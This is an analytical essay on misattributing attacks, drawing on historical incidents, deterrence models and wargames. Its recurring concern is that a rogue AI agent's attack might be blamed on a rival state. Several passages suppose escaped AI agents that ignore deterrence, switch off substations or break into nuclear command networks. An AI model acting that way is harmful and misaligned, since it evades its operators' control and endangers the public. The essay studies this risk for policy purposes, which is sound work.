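The 2026 war on Iran made the country an obvious suspect when American infrastructure failed. Officials suspected Iran of that July's attacks on Minnesota's water utilities. They may have been right, but their assessment became public only through a leaked memo, so outsiders had little evidence to check.

Four months later, between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. Many people suspected an attack, though there may not have been one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem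 from AI.

Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, reported that online speculation about the outages ranged from malicious actors to "unchecked AI". In *Six Days in November*, the commentator Grech (2026) describes viral videos that linked the outages to the sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe, which he attributes to Iran. He found that nobody spreading the story had produced evidence. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reported that officials were still trying to calm these fears on 18 November.

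It was better to start with the usual cause of such failures. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) drew on more than a decade of reporting on computer security. He blamed big outages on decades of underinvestment in old systems and argued that they are almost never cyberattacks.

AI had an indirect role. Organisations were rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found, and such fixes can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this work. Many people had therefore thought of AI without prompting, but they suspected an AI attacker when a rushed update was the more likely cause.

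No state faced retaliation over the outages. The operators could examine their own failed systems, and they had an ordinary explanation to offer.

### Why some mistakes lasted longer than others

| Incident | First suspect | Position in December 2026 | Action against the suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Russia | Ukrainian ex-officer on trial | No known retaliation |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Russia | Almost certainly a Ukrainian missile; corrected within a day | None |
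| Yi Peng 3, 2024 | The ship's crew, possibly acting for Russia | Intent unknown | Month-long standoff over the ship |
| Eagle S, 2024 | Russia | Case back in the lower court | Police seized the ship |
| Havana syndrome, from 2016 | Cuba, then Russia | Cause and culprit disputed | US expelled 15 Cuban diplomats |
| Airport drones, 2025 | Russia | Many sightings unconfirmed | None against Russia |
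| US outages, 2026 | Hackers, Iran or AI | No evidence of an attack | None |

The correction at Przewodów was fast mainly because NATO had its own evidence. Allied radar had tracked the missile and the wreckage was on Polish soil, so nobody had to trust Russia's denial. Ukraine had also been firing air-defence missiles nearby, which suggested an obvious alternative explanation. Leaders also waited long enough to use this information. Poland considered asking its allies for formal emergency consultations but decided against it once the evidence pointed to Ukraine.

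In the slower cases, one of these conditions was missing. The Nord Stream evidence was on the seabed or in classified files, and Sweden, citing national security, declined a formal joint inquiry with Germany. China controlled access to the Yi Peng 3. Investigators of Havana syndrome could not match the symptoms to a particular weapon or even a particular event.

An attack by a rogue AI would probably resemble these slower cases, because the best evidence would be in the AI operator's logs, whereas at Przewodów the accusing side could check its own records.

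### Accusing too soon or too late

Critics complain that governments accuse their rivals too quickly. Podolyak blamed Russia within a day of the Nord Stream explosions, and Pistorius ruled out an accident before anyone had inspected the Yi Peng 3. Politicians can defend early accusations as a deterrent to further attacks, but both men were more certain than the evidence allowed.

Others complain that governments avoid naming the real culprits. After the first Eagle S ruling, the maritime lawyer Henrik Ringbom warned that ships could keep breaking cables without consequences if the country whose flag they flew did not care. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the CIA, Havana Syndrome Was Put to Rest* (2026) argues that the CIA should not have closed the question of Havana syndrome.

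A government may also be slow to accuse a friendly state. Germany is one of Ukraine's main supporters, and its government has declined to comment on the Hamburg trial. Clemens Fischer, an international law expert, told the broadcaster ARD that Germany would find it "very difficult to continue supporting Ukraine unconditionally" if the court found that the Ukrainian government was involved. That prospect gives Berlin a reason to keep quiet, but its stated reason, that the courts have not reached a verdict, could also explain its silence.

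When a government stays silent, outsiders often can't tell whether it lacks evidence or is hiding it. A government would be sensible to ask AI companies to search their logs before accusing a rival, but some of its citizens would probably suspect a cover-up.

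## Wars begun or widened over misread incidents

None of those recent disputes led to military retaliation against the suspected state. Some older incidents did lead to war, although the accused state probably did not cause them or the attacker's identity remains uncertain. Officials seem to have made honest mistakes about the sinking of the USS *Maine* in 1898 and the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964. The aircraft that bombed Košice in 1941 remain unidentified. The accusing side staged the incidents at Mukden in 1931 and Mainila in 1939.

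### Honest error: the *Maine* and the Gulf of Tonkin

At 9.40 p.m. on 15 February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing 266 of the 354 men on board. The ship had arrived three weeks earlier to protect American interests during Cuba's revolt against Spain. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, believed at once that the ship was under attack and posted sentries to repel boarders, according to *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, an American admiral's later reinvestigation (Rickover, 1976).

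A naval court of inquiry concluded on 21 March that a mine had set off the *Maine*'s ammunition, but it did not name a culprit. Its main evidence was the keel, which had bent into an inverted V. The court heard only one technical expert, who doubted that an explosion inside the ship could have done this. Spain's inquiry objected that nobody had seen the column of water or the dead fish that a mine usually leaves. It also noted that the ship stored coal, which can catch fire by itself, next to ammunition. Congress declared war on 25 April, 69 days after the explosion.

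When the US Navy exposed the wreck in 1911, a second board rejected the court's explanation of the keel but still blamed a mine, about 45 feet further back. For Rickover's study, two specialists in explosions and ship damage re-examined the 1911 photographs. They found none of the tearing they would expect from a mine, and concluded that a coal fire had probably ignited the ammunition. The 1898 court had considered this unlikely. According to its report, reproduced by the US Naval History and Heritage Command, an officer had inspected the coal bunker that day and the fire alarms were working. Rickover replied that the inspection took place nearly 12 hours before the explosion, long enough for a fire to develop.

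The cause of the *Maine* explosion is still not fully settled. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* mentions recent computer analysis suggesting that a fairly small external charge could have set off the ammunition. The *Maine* is therefore only a probable case of honest error.

Rickover doubted that an inquiry would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American or friendly port. The court already thought an attack likely because of where the ship was, and it then treated an ambiguous piece of bent metal as proof.

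North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack that never happened. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at targets that kept appearing and disappearing on its radar, while pilots overhead saw no boats.

Hanyok's study for the National Security Agency (NSA), *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, concluded that North Vietnamese boats did not attack two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on the night of 4 August 1964. Sonar operators had mistaken the noise of the destroyers' own sharp turns for torpedoes. The crews were expecting an attack because a Marine listening post had misinterpreted an intercepted North Vietnamese message. A Navy post thought the same message was about refuelling, and the boats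 named in the message spent the night on salvage work.

Within an hour of the supposed battle, Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, reported that it left "many doubts". President Lyndon Johnson still approved air strikes within three hours of the battle's end. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation in which North Vietnam seemed to report losing two boats. The translation convinced senior officials, but Hanyok found that it had probably combined two separate messages. Even the analysts were unsure which battle it described. They connected it with 4 August because the times matched, a decision that Hanyok likened to a coin toss. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August.

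The NSA's later handling of the evidence was less innocent. Its official chronology included only six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports, and all six could be read as signs of North Vietnamese aggression. Hanyok found no sign that anyone had invented evidence. He thought the staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. An official NSA reply, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), found his argument that no attack occurred convincing. However, Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) says the reply set out to refute other statements in his study.

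Senators were already sceptical in 1968, but Hanyok's study appeared in 2001, and only in a classified journal. History News Network cites a *New York Times* report that senior NSA officials resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), the agency released nearly 200 documents on the incident in 2005 and 2006.

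The United States had intercepted messages that could have cleared North Vietnam of attacking American destroyers on 4 August 1964. Some told North Vietnamese boats to avoid the destroyers, and a North Vietnamese summary of the week's fighting, sent on 6 August, mentioned no battle on the 4th. The NSA left this evidence out of its reports. If a rogue AI attacked during a crisis, intercepted messages could clear the rival only if analysts recognised their importance and passed them on.

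### An unknown attacker: Košice

On 26 June 1941, three unidentified aircraft bombed Košice, then in Hungary and now in Slovakia. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union four days earlier, and Hungary had stayed out of the fighting. The news reached Budapest at 1.45 p.m., along with reports that some bomb fragments had Russian writing.

By about 2 p.m., Chief of the General Staff Henrik Werth and Defence Minister Károly Bartha were telling the head of state, Miklós Horthy, that the Soviet Union was responsible. The cabinet agreed to war that day. Hungarian aircraft bombed a Soviet town at dawn the next day, and Prime Minister László Bárdossy announced later that morning that Hungary was at war.

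Some people in the government had reasons to doubt Soviet responsibility. Three days before the bombing, the Soviet foreign minister had offered to support Hungary's claims on Romanian territory in return for neutrality, but Bárdossy did not tell his cabinet. István Bethlen, a former prime minister, wrote to Horthy that the bombing was probably an accident. Horthy read the letter only after Hungary had declared war.

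The bombers' nationality was still unknown more than 40 years later, according to Borsányi's German-language review of the evidence, *Die neueren östlichen Veröffentlichungen und westlichen Erkenntnisse über den »Casus Belli«*. One popular theory is that Soviet crews mistook Košice for Prešov, a nearby city in Slovakia, which was already at war with the Soviet Union. *Analysis of the bombing of Kassa (Košice) based on Slovak archival sources* (2023) considers this unlikely, because the archives record no Soviet violations of Slovak airspace that June or July.

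Other theories blame German or Hungarian officers who wanted Hungary in the war, or airmen from Czechoslovakia, Slovakia or Romania. These theories have problems too. For example, the bombs seem to have weighed 100 kilograms, but the German air force normally used 50- and 250-kilogram bombs. *Assumptions and ideas related to the bombing of Kassa, then and now* reviews 80 years of such theories and says they need more archival research.

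Of the five cases, Košice most resembles the invented attack on the substations. The damage was real, a physical clue pointed to a state that officials already feared, and they settled on a culprit in about 15 minutes.

### Staged incidents: Mukden and Mainila

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway that the army guarded near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the track soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked a Chinese barracks that night and held the city by morning.

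The plotters also deceived their own government. Ministers in Tokyo tried to limit the fighting but could not control the army, which overran most of Manchuria within five months. A League of Nations commission reported in 1932 that the army's actions that night were not legitimate self-defence, but did not say outright that Japanese officers had planted the explosives. After the Second World War, Japanese officers confirmed the plot in testimony and memoirs.

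The deception at Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border, came from the Soviet leadership. On 26 November 1939, the Soviet government said Finnish artillery had killed four Soviet soldiers there. Finland replied that its guns were out of range and that its border guards had seen the shots come from the Soviet side. It proposed a joint investigation. The Soviet Union cancelled the two countries' non-aggression treaty on 28 November and invaded Finland two days later.

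Few foreign governments believed the Soviet story, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union that December. In the 1990s, a Russian historian who examined the records of the unit at Mainila found no sign of the reported deaths.

Leaders who wrongly blamed a rival state for a rogue AI's attack might sincerely believe the accusation. The Mukden and Mainila incidents were staged, so they are poor guides to how honest mistakes happen. They are still useful evidence about motive, because the people who staged them evidently thought an incident would make it easier to start a war.

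| Incident | State blamed | Time until war or military action | What later evidence indicates | When this became clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Maine*, 1898 | Spain | 69 days | Probably an accidental fire | 1976, but still disputed |
| Mukden, 1931 | China | Same night | Japanese officers staged it | After 1945 |
| Mainila, 1939 | Finland | 4 days | Soviet forces staged it | Doubted at once; archival evidence in the 1990s |
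| Košice, 1941 | Soviet Union | Less than a day | Attackers unknown | Still unresolved |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | North Vietnam | Strikes approved within 3 hours | No attack took place | 2005, after years of public doubt |

### Did the incidents cause the wars?

Many historians think leaders in most of these cases already wanted to fight and used the incident as a pretext. This is clearly true of Mukden and Mainila. In Hungary, Werth had ordered plans in May 1941 for an offensive against the Soviet Union. *Az 1941. júniusi magyar hadba lépés nemzetközi vonatkozásai*, Olasz's study of Hungary's entry into the war, describes extremely strong pressure to join from inside the country and from Germany.

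The Hungarian historian Ignác Romsics supports the argument with a comparison. During the Second World War, German aircraft bombed neutral Ireland by mistake, and American aircraft bombed neutral Sweden and Switzerland. None of these countries went to war over the bombings, because their governments were not looking for a reason to fight.

Johnson's response to a second false alarm in the Gulf of Tonkin is a closer comparison. On 18 September 1964, two American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. Commanders prepared another retaliatory strike, but military leaders also ordered a search of the area. The search found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

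Six weeks after the first case, the same president faced the same adversary and very similar evidence. But by then Congress had passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let him use force in South-East Asia as he saw fit. If the August incident was a pretext, he no longer needed one. The military's search for wreckage before any strike may also have mattered, and one comparison can't separate the two explanations.

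Even when leaders want war, an incident can decide when it starts and persuade others to accept it. Johnson's officials drafted a resolution in June 1964, but he put it aside because he feared it would damage his moderate image before the November election. After the supposed attack in August, only two senators voted against the new version.

Hungary is the best evidence for this view. On 23 June 1941, Bartha urged the cabinet to declare war, but Bárdossy refused and the ministers agreed only to break diplomatic relations. Three days later, after the bombing, all but one of the ministers supported war. *A hadba lépés felelősségéről* (1998), a Hungarian study of who was responsible, places more blame on Horthy and Werth than on Bárdossy, and argues that Horthy had committed the country before the cabinet met. But Horthy too had hesitated until the bombing.

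This does not prove that Hungary would otherwise have stayed neutral. German pressure would have continued, and another border incident might have had the same effect. Hanyok makes a similar point about Vietnam when he lists real attacks that Johnson could have used to justify the resolution, including the one on 2 August. But delay can matter, because leaders may change their minds, lose an election or see the war turn against a potential ally.

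The *Maine* fits the pretext theory least well. President William McKinley pressed Spain hard, but he resisted calls to rush into war and still hoped for Spanish concessions in early April. Rickover thought war might have been avoided if the court had found an internal explosion or an unknown cause, though he considered the chance slim.

McKinley also used the explosion as an argument against Spain without proving who caused it. He told Congress that the loss of the *Maine* showed Spain could not keep a visiting American ship safe in Havana. The US government used similar reasoning against Cuba over Havana syndrome. If a rogue AI attacked through servers in a rival state, a government could likewise punish the rival for failing to stop it.

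An attack by a rogue AI would probably make the most difference to a leader who, like McKinley, was undecided about going to war. A leader determined to fight could use another incident or stage one, and one who wanted peace would have reason to keep looking for other explanations. An undecided leader might be swayed by the first official report.

### Two false alarms that did not lead to war

In September 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were extremely tense. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more.

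The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he had doubts about the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who reportedly had the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch in front of him. Within minutes, radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came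 close to launching anything.

In both cases, people could check the warning against another source, such as ground radar or the rocket's later path. Neither alarm came from a government looking for a reason to fight, and relations between Russia and the West were fairly good in 1995. The alarms also caused no damage to avenge. Britain and Russia avoided war even after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in 1904. They submitted the dispute to an international inquiry instead.

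Petrov and Herrick both doubted the warnings they received, but their doubts had different effects. Petrov's superiors were waiting for his report. Herrick's message reached Washington alongside intercepts that seemed to confirm an attack, and officials who had already started planning a response believed the intercepts.

A cyberattack would be harder to dismiss than either false alarm. Officials can tell that a missile warning was false within about half an hour if nothing lands. If an AI agent has switched off two substations, the outage is real, and waiting half an hour won't reveal who was responsible.

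### Why these cases give no rate

Historians remember these five incidents largely because wars followed them. They are much less likely to study a mysterious explosion or stray bomb that two governments ignored. Nobody has a complete list of incidents in which one state wrongly blamed another, so nobody can calculate how often such mistakes lead to war. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 are also a selected sample, since they are famous for how badly they could have ended.

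Misattribution can widen a conflict when leaders are already inclined to fight. Hungary joined a war within a day of an unexplained attack, and the United States bombed North Vietnam over an attack that never happened. But both countries were responding to what they believed were military attacks, and governments have usually responded less violently to cyberattacks.

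## Whether a wrongly blamed state would be attacked in return

A government that blames the wrong state for an attack does not have to retaliate. Hungary in 1941 and the United States in 1964 struck back within hours, but they thought they were responding to bombs and torpedoes. Governments have often left cyberattacks unanswered, or responded with sanctions, even when they were fairly sure who was responsible.

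### The retaliation threshold

Retaliation is partly a gamble on whether the suspect is guilty. Let B be the benefit of punishing the true culprit, C the cost of punishing an innocent state, and p the probability that the suspect is guilty. On average, retaliation gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger than the loss when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose punishing an innocent state would do three times as much harm as punishing the culprit would do good, so that B is 1 and C is 3. The threshold is then 3/4, and the government should hold back unless it is more than 75 per cent sure. In a crisis, punishing the culprit might also prevent the next attack or reassure frightened allies. If that raises B to 3, the threshold falls to 3/6, or 50 per cent. With the same evidence, a government that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's guilt would hold back in calm times but retaliate in the crisis.

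The harm from a mistake can also rise in a crisis. An innocent rival that has nuclear weapons, or an army already moving, might respond by starting a war. If this harm, C, rose from 3 to 9 while B was 3, the threshold would go back up to 75 per cent.

A high threshold gives little protection against a confident mistake. In the earlier example of how a crisis shifts priors, investigators became 96.9 per cent sure that a state had attacked the power grid. If they could think of only one state with a motive, they would be that sure it was responsible, which is enough to meet any of these thresholds. The matching logs from an AI company lowered the figure to 18.3 per cent, below all of them.

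The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. For the government that is 60 per cent sure, with B and C both at 3, retaliating now is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.6. If a week's investigation were certain to reveal the truth, the government could retaliate only against a guilty rival, which would be worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 1.2. Real investigations are not certain to reveal the truth, but requesting an AI company's logs might still justify a few days' delay.

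### Why one aggressive suspect emboldens the others

The formula treats the probability of guilt as given. In practice it depends on how often each suspect attacks, and that depends on how likely each one thinks it is to be punished. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of this circle. It works as follows:

1. At most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike, and decides whether to take it.
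2. The defender sees some evidence, which may be misleading. It may miss a real attack, see an attack that never happened, or connect a real attack with the wrong attacker.
3. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty, using both the evidence and how often each suspect tends to attack.
4. It retaliates against a suspect if that probability is high enough. The threshold is the same as the one above, written in different units.
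5. Potential attackers know all this, and strike only if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, then after any attack the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less. The others face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too.

In a hypothetical case, two states, X and Y, attack equally often, and a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if X is responsible as if Y is. When the defender sees that evidence, X is 67 per cent likely to be guilty. If Y starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence makes X only 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If the defender retaliates only when guilt is more than 50 per cent likely, X can now attack without being punished, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

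Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why Russian hackers posed as North Korean and Iranian ones. Both countries were already notorious for hacking, which made them convincing culprits. In an extended version of the model, states are most likely to imitate aggressive states and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

### When better detection backfires

Better detection can weaken deterrence if it reveals more attacks without revealing who carried them out. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Some Saudi attacks leave a clue that no Israeli attack leaves, so Iran retaliates whenever it finds that clue. Other evidence makes Iran about 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough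 for it to retaliate. Under these conditions, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The Saudi clue no longer proves who attacked, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees that clue, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, which weakens the case against Israel as well. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

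In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect. The United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and can find it in a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, American officials are more doubtful that North Korea attacked at all, and they retaliate less. North Korea then attacks on 33 per cent of its chances, up from 25 per cent.

In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, because the defender can then trust the alarms that remain. So does detecting more attacks of a kind that investigators can reliably attribute.

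Researchers in 2026 got better at noticing AI agents on other people's websites, but in several cases could not tell whose agents they were. In the model, that kind of progress would weaken deterrence because a government would be less sure whom to punish, which would make guilty states bolder. The same uncertainty would also make the government less likely to attack an innocent state.

A government that could commit itself in advance would usually do best to retaliate more after clear evidence and sometimes less after ambiguous evidence. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three researchers, warns that responding forcefully to every cyberattack risks hitting the wrong party.

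### The blame game

A government usually has to decide whether to accuse anyone before it decides whether to attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the decision to accuse as a game between an attacker and a victim. The victim wants to know whether the suspect is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. This could be because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage the suspect diplomatically.

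Four quantities matter:

- v is the victim's estimate of the probability that the suspect is vulnerable.
- g is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable suspect.
- F is the cost of blaming a suspect who can shrug it off, such as looking weak or provoking a counterattack.
- n is the cost of doing nothing, such as public anger.

Blaming the suspect gives the victim an average payoff of v × g − (1 − v) × F, while silence gives −n, so blame is better when v is greater than (F − n) / (g + F). If g is 2, F is 3 and n is 0, the victim should accuse only a suspect who is more than 60 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 1, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. Once n reaches 3, the threshold is zero, and the government does better by accusing even a suspect it probably can't hurt than by staying silent.

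This explains why some states stay silent after an attack. Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, probably because it had no good way to respond and accusing Israel would have made that obvious.

Edwards and colleagues also asked when an accident or a mischievous third party could ruin peace between two states. The victim must first believe the other state is responsible and find blaming it worthwhile. The accused state must then find it worthwhile to attack in turn. Both conditions have to hold, so a misattributed attack can end without going further than a public accusation. The risk is higher when one side is much worse at attribution than the other. A state that expects to be attacked without being able to identify the attacker may decide it has little to lose by striking first.

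### An attacker that no threat deters

Both models assume an attacker that cares about being punished. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that this assumption may fail for a powerful rogue AI. Such an AI might not notice a threat, weigh it as a government would, or change its behaviour in response. The paper also says AI could produce attacks that nobody can confidently attribute, which would weaken deterrence against states too.

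An AI that ignores threats is the extreme case of Baliga and colleagues' aggressive suspect. If a government knows such systems exist, it will be slower to blame any particular state, and some states will take advantage of its doubts. If it doesn't know, it will misjudge from the start who is likely to be responsible. Suppose rogue agents cause 12 of every 20 attacks that leave a certain kind of evidence, and a rival causes the other eight. A well-informed government would put the probability of the rival's guilt at 40 per cent and would not retaliate, even at the crisis threshold of 50 per cent. A government that had never considered rogue agents would blame the rival for all 20.

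Retaliating against a wrongly blamed state would also fail to stop the attacks, because that state does not control the AI. When a guilty state calls off its hackers after a warning, its adversary can take the quiet as a sign that the warning worked. If the AI carried on, the government that had just retaliated might conclude that the rival was defying it and retaliate more forcefully. A more careful government could take the continued attacks as evidence of the rival's innocence, particularly if the rival was being attacked as well.

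Deterrence could still work on the operator. A company that runs AI agents can be sued, fined or shut down, so it has reason to control them better. That affects how the agents behave before they escape, but it gives a government no way to threaten an agent that is already loose.

### How governments have responded so far

The historical record is quite reassuring. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded that cyber operations to date had "not been escalatory". They drew on a catalogue of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, most of which involved spying or fairly minor disruption.

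Even very costly cyberattacks have drawn limited responses. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) cites a study by Abramson and Baram which found that states tend to look for face-saving ways to avoid escalation after a cyberattack, even when they are highly confident about who was responsible.

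Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that secrecy and deniability make it easier for both sides to hold back, because a leader can ignore an attack that the public hasn't noticed or can't easily attribute to anyone. They also argue that governments are reluctant to lose access to an adversary's network by using it for a destructive attack, because that access is valuable for spying. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that cyberattacks usually do less physical damage than other weapons, so victims find them easier to tolerate.

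Two cases went further. On 15 July 2022, a destructive cyberattack took down Albanian government services. Albania hosts an Iranian opposition group, and an investigation with help from Microsoft and the FBI pointed to Iran, which denied responsibility. On 7 September, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. Within days, another cyberattack disrupted Albania's border control system. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered asking NATO to treat the July incident as an attack on the whole alliance but decided against it.

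Albania took nearly eight weeks and had expert help before it acted. If investigators had been wrong, Iran would have lost an embassy over something it did not do. Losing an embassy is a modest penalty compared with an air strike, but it would also have removed one of the channels Iran could have used to offer evidence of its innocence.

Israel went further in May 2019. It bombed a building that it said housed hackers from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza. Israel said it had already stopped a cyberattack by the group. Baliga and colleagues describe the strike as apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. But the two sides were already in the middle of several days of heavy fighting, with hundreds of rockets coming from Gaza and Israeli aircraft bombing targets across the territory.

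The one clear case of bombing in response to hacking happened during a conflict, when another air strike would do Israel little further political harm. That is worrying for a state wrongly blamed in wartime. It is much weaker evidence of how Israel would have reacted to the same cyberattack in a month without fighting.

### What people choose in surveys and wargames

Researchers have also asked people to make decisions in imaginary crises. These experiments can test reactions to attacks more serious than any that have happened, though participants know that nobody will die.

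*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an experiment in which wargame players and 800 online respondents decided how to handle an international crisis. About 52 per cent of the respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic step, and 18 per cent wanted an escalatory attack. Players in the role of Chinese leaders tended to wait and gather intelligence. Jensen and Valeriano concluded from further games and surveys, in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without military force.

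Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed people about hypothetical attacks that did the same damage with different weapons. When an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was a conventional attack and 62 per cent if it was nuclear, according to Good Authority, a political science website. People seem to treat cyberattacks as separate and less serious. Still, 42 per cent is a lot of support for bombing another country, and the reassuring record includes nothing close to an AI causing thousands of deaths.

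Public support for retaliation also depends on how certain the government is about the culprit, according to a survey of 2,025 people described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). Respondents chose between possible responses to an attack on the United States. One option might involve a 70 per cent chance that China was responsible, and another a 40 per cent chance that Britain was. Governments rarely publish such figures, though, so when a leader simply names a culprit, the public has no stated uncertainty to take into account.

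An experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), found that Americans' preferred response to an attack depended heavily on the harm done and on who was responsible. They were more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organisation than against individuals unconnected to either. Misattributing a rogue AI's attack to a state would therefore tend to raise support for retaliation, even before anyone had considered how strong the evidence was.

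Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment comes closest to the problem of an unknown sponsor. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to respond to an attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor.

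After a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose a response the researchers classed as escalation, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a cyberattack leaves more room for a stronger response. But the cadets' choices also differed from chance. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-backed group, 54 per cent escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected from random choices. Responses to cyberattacks were milder overall than responses to armed attacks, although about a third of the cadets wanted to respond with physical force.

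When the scenario named no sponsor, 58 per cent of cadets guessed that there was one. They most often guessed Iran, followed by China and Russia. The detail that the group had crossed the border into Somalia encouraged such guesses a little, but the cadets had no evidence against any of these countries. But only 8 per cent wanted to strike the state they suspected, while 72 per cent preferred to go after the insurgents.

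The cadets could punish the visible insurgents and leave their supposed sponsor alone. A government that mistook a rogue AI's attack for a state operation would have only the state to retaliate against. It could still choose a mild response, such as sanctions or a limited cyberattack, and the other experiments suggest that many people would prefer one.

### Intrusions into nuclear command

Even researchers who think cyber operations rarely escalate make an exception for nuclear weapons. A state depends on computer networks to detect an attack, pass on orders and control its missiles. If it found an intruder in those networks during a crisis, it might fear that an enemy was about to disarm it. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that this fear could push a state to use some of its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

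*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this fear in 115 wargames with 580 players, more than half of them senior professionals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably hack their nuclear command system and stop them from launching. Others had the same ability against the enemy, some had both the vulnerability and the ability, and some had neither.

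| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It could hack the enemy's system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| The enemy could hack its system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to strike first. Many players said it made them more cautious, because they were no longer sure their own weapons would work. The teams that took the greatest risks thought they could switch off the enemy's weapons, and some combined that hack with air strikes on nuclear forces.

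The overall result is encouraging, because a rogue AI that broke into one country's nuclear command network would create the fear without giving the other country any new weapon. It is less encouraging that several teams tried to protect themselves by giving lower-level commanders launch authority or planning to automate the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under those orders, an AI agent that disabled the system could set off a nuclear war without anyone in the cabinet deciding who was responsible.

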